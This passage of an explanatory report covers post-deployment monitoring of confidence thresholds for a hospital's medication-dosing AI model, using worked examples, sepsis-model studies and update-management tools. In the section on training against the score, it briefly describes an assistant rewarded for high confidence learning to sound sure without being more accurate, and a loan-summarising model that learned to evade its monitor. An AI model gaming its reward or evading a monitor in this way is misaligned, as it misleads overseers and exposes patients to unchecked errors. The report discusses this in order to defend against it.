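If $e$ is the share of all answers that are wrong, the error rate above the threshold is

$$\frac{0.15e}{0.15e+0.7125(1-e)},$$

which passes 10% once $e$ is above about 0.35. A hospital that watched only AUROC would miss the failure. ECE would reveal it, but only after pharmacists had judged a new set of answers. The share of answers above the threshold needs no judgements, and a fall from 60% to 49% would be clear within a few hundred answers.

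The real result would probably be worse, because harder questions tend to produce subtler errors. In the invented pilot, about a third of the subtle errors scored above 0.90. If all 200 extra errors were also subtle and scored the same way, the error rate among answers scoring above 0.90 would be 18%.

*Clinical AI Beyond Development* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 18 studies of medical AI after development. One found that calibration got worse while discrimination stayed fairly stable, and linked the decline partly to changes in case mix and in how common the outcome was.

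### The Epic Sepsis Model

A pilot result can also stop applying when a score is moved to a new site. Epic, which sells patient-record software, released a model in 2018 that scored patients every 15 minutes for their risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of US hospitals used it. Epic reported AUROCs of 0.76 to 0.83.

In 2021, Andrew Wong and other University of Michigan researchers published an independent test of the model on 38,455 stays at the university's hospitals, 2,552 of them with sepsis. The model's AUROC was 0.63. With alerts at a score of 6 or higher, it flagged 18% of all stays but missed 67% of those with sepsis, and only 12% of the flagged stays involved sepsis. It identified just 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time.

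Part of the gap came from different reference judgements. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which the researchers considered too imprecise, although one of them said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong (University of Michigan, *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*). The model may also have relied on doctors' suspicions, since it did no better than chance when it used only data from before patients received treatment or tests (University of Michigan, *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors’ suspicions*, 2024).

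In 2022, Epic released a second version that hospitals can tune on their own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems. The table shows results with each system's cut-off set to catch 60% of sepsis cases.

| Health system | Sepsis rate | AUROC | Cut-off | Flagged patients with sepsis |
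|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

The old version's AUROCs ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 across the four sites, and the new version beat it at every one, but no single cut-off would have suited them all. Although MetroHealth had the best AUROC, a smaller share of its alerts were correct than at Oregon, because sepsis was much rarer at MetroHealth. As of August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations used the new version and more than 100 still used the original.

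### A new model, prompt or formulary

An update can make a threshold unreliable even when it makes the assistant more accurate. Suppose the invented assistant gets a new model that answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly, up from 800. If the new model also gives higher confidence scores, 900 of its answers might score 0.90 or higher, including 60 of its 100 errors. The error rate above the threshold would then be 6.7%, and the number of unchecked errors would have doubled.

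Staff might not know that an assistant's behaviour has changed. Zhou (2026) points out in *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software* that new model versions, prompts and source documents can alter that behaviour without any visible change to the code of the product that contains the assistant.

A formulary update can make correct answers wrong. Suppose the invented hospital lowers the maximum dose of one drug, but the assistant keeps searching an old copy of the formulary. If 12 of the 570 correct answers above the threshold gave the old maximum, the error rate rises from 5% to 7%. Monitoring the questions, answers and scores would not detect this, because they are the same as before. The hospital can detect it by rerunning stored questions about each drug on the day its entry changes.

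### Training and selection against the score

A score can also stop applying when someone uses it as a target. Suppose the invented supplier tries ten prompts on the same questions and keeps the one with the fewest errors above 0.90. Even if every prompt has a true error rate of 5%, the best of the ten will show only about 22 errors in 600 answers (3.7%) by luck. If the ten results are independent, the chance that at least one meets the hospital's limit of 19 errors is about 18%, compared with 2% for a single prompt.

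Training can do more damage because it changes the answers. An assistant rewarded for high scores may learn to sound sure, or to give the same answer every time, without getting more doses right. The loan-summarising model described earlier learned to get past its monitor in a similar way.

Suppose such training raises the share of the invented assistant's answers above the threshold from 60% to 90%. If the 300 extra answers include 100 errors, the error rate among accepted answers is now 14%. The hospital should therefore be as suspicious of a sudden rise in the share of high scores as of a fall. The hospital should also keep some test questions that nobody uses for training, tuning or choosing prompts, and that the supplier never sees.

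### Why records after launch can mislead

Once people act on a score, they can change the evidence used to judge it. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that predicts dangerously low blood pressure in patients with sepsis. If doctors respond with fluids and hydrocortisone and the patient's blood pressure holds, the correct warning looks like a false alarm.

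The opposite can happen when a prediction leads doctors to withhold treatment. Balcarcel and colleagues imagine a hospital that denies ECMO (using a machine to oxygenate the blood) to patients with a predicted survival below 10%. If the model puts stem-cell transplant patients in that group, more of them die, and their deaths seem to confirm the prediction. Retraining the model on those deaths lowers its survival predictions for such patients even further.

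Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools in the Presence of Confounding Medical Interventions*, derive a correction for the first problem. Suppose an invented model raises 100 alerts, 40 of those patients would have deteriorated, and treatment prompted by the alerts saves 20 of them. The records show that 20% of alerts were right. Adding back the prevented cases gives the true figure:

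$$0.20+\frac{20}{100}=0.40.$$

In simulations by Ansari and colleagues, the observed share of correct alerts was off by about 65% when the chance of treatment rose by 16 percentage points, even though the model was no worse. To correct this error, the hospital must estimate how many cases treatment prevented, which requires assumptions it can't fully test.

Good statistics after deployment do not necessarily mean that a model is safe or useful. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* shows that a harmful model can keep a good AUROC, and that a model that is well calibrated both before and after deployment is not useful for treatment decisions.

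An expert panel's verdicts avoid most of this problem, because whether a dose was right doesn't depend on what people did with it. If the invented hospital instead judged answers by whether patients came to harm, higher scores would seem to predict harm, because pharmacists would have corrected most low-scoring errors in time. Incident reports would make the score look too good. If wards noticed and reported only 3 of the 30 unchecked errors, the error rate for answers scoring above 0.90 would appear to be 0.5%. The weighting described earlier for selective checks couldn't correct this, because nobody chose the reported errors at random.

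Wong and colleagues faced a version of this problem because their definition of sepsis depended partly on doctors ordering antibiotics and cultures. The model's alerts may have prompted those orders, which could have inflated its accuracy. They were somewhat reassured that sepsis rates did not differ significantly from earlier ones.

### A continuing random audit

The hospital therefore needs to keep checking some high-scoring answers after launch. Suppose 600 of the invented assistant's answers score at least 0.90 each month, and a computer picks 60 at random. Prescribers don't know which ones. Two pharmacists rate each of the 60 under the same blinded conditions as in the pilot. At three minutes per rating, this takes six of the 30 hours that the plan saves each month. If possible, the pharmacists should rate each answer on the day it is given, so that the ward can still correct a wrong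 dose.

The hospital also needs a rule for when to act, such as returning to full checks after finding seven or more errors in a month. Under this rule, an assistant with a true error rate of 5% will trigger a false alarm about once in three years. If the rate rises to 12.3%, the audit has a 62% chance of detecting the rise in the first month and an 85% chance within two months. The chance of detecting a rise to 8% is only 20% each month, so the hospital should also look at several months together. Any severe error should prompt an immediate review.

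Ansari and colleagues discuss a more disruptive kind of random sample, in which a hospital withholds a model's output for some patients. This gives clean evidence about the model's predictions, but could put those patients at risk once the model is part of normal care. The dosing audit mostly avoids this risk because it only adds a check.

### AEGIS

*AEGIS* (Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues, *npj Digital Medicine*, 2026) describes software for managing updates to medical AI. After each retraining, the software rejects the new version, sends it for clinical review, approves it with extra monitoring, or approves it outright. It can separately raise an alarm about the version already in use. This matters when both versions are unsafe, because rejecting the update would leave patients with a failing model.

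In one test, a sepsis model initially caught 72.3% of cases in a fixed test set. A later version caught 70.2%, which was above the safety floor of 65% but far enough below the original result that AEGIS sent it for clinical review. After the researchers deliberately corrupted the new data, the model caught only 42.8%, and AEGIS rejected it and raised the alarm. AUROC only fell from 0.92 to 0.91.

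The researchers designed these failures to trigger particular decisions, so the test shows that the rules run correctly but not that they catch unplanned failures. A fairer test used real patients from two hospitals to see whether AEGIS could detect a change of site from the model's input data. AEGIS raised no false alarms, but at the preset cut-off it detected none of the changes with batches of 100 patients, 11% with 200, and all of them with 500, so a small hospital could wait a long time for a warning.

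The detector also monitors only inputs, so it would miss the hypothetical formulary change. Afdideh and colleagues acknowledge another gap: a model's average performance can stay the same while the cases it is uncertain about change. This is especially important for confidence scores. Their study used retrospective data and illustrative limits, and it included no language models. Evidence from live use is generally scarce, and El Arab and colleagues found that most of it comes from radiology and wealthy countries.

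### Full revalidation or a bridging test?

*Towards AI-Assisted Clinical Trial Matching* (Fang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) sets a stricter rule for TrialGPT 2.0, a language-model system that suggests clinical trials for patients. Any substantive change to the underlying model, prompts, search component, list of trials or matching policy creates a new version, which needs to be revalidated locally before clinical use.

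It is hard to decide which changes count as substantive. During their six-month live study, Fang and colleagues refreshed the list of trials every week, presumably as routine maintenance. They also report a similar overall pattern of performance when they replaced GPT-4.1 with two newer models. That is encouraging, but the system labels a trial "Highly Recommended" when its score is above 90 out of 100, and a new model might use that scale differently.

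Full revalidation also takes a lot of time. Judging 1,000 answers would take the invented hospital's pharmacists about 106 hours, which is more than the plan saves in four months after subtracting the time spent on the audit. If the supplier changed the model every three months and the hospital fully revalidated it each time, the plan would take more time than it saved.

A bridging test takes less rating time. The hospital runs the old and new versions on the same stored questions, and pharmacists rate only the answers whose content has changed. Suppose 120 of 1,000 answers have changed, which takes about 12 hours to rate. The new version adds 14 accepted errors and removes 6, so the total rises from 30 to 38. Because both versions answered the same questions, the 95% interval for the change is about −1 to 17. With a separate set of 1,000 questions for each version, it would be about −8 to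 24.

But stored questions can't show how the new version handles the kidney unit, and they become less useful each time someone uses them to choose between versions. Small losses can also add up. If the hospital accepted each update that was no more than one percentage point worse than the last, five updates could raise the error rate from 5% to 10%. The hospital should therefore compare every new version with the original result as well as with the previous version.

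The limit on permitted loss also needs to be set carefully. In a second AEGIS test, on brain-tumour images, the rules rejected five versions in a row for scoring below the last approved one. The first fell short by only 0.019 on a scale from 0 to 1. Afdideh and colleagues found that a slightly looser limit would have let these versions through.

For a small prompt edit or a routine formulary update, a bridging test and a larger audit for the next month are probably enough. A new model, scoring method, threshold or group of users needs new cases. The hypothetical hospital could collect them by returning to full checks for the first 300 high-scoring answers, which would take about two weeks. If 15 were wrong, the interval for the error rate would be about 3% to 8%. A sample of this size is large enough to detect a serious failure, but this result would not show that the rate is below 5%. A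 hospital whose supplier replaces the model every few weeks would spend much of its time doing full checks, so it should either insist on a fixed version or keep the full checks in place.
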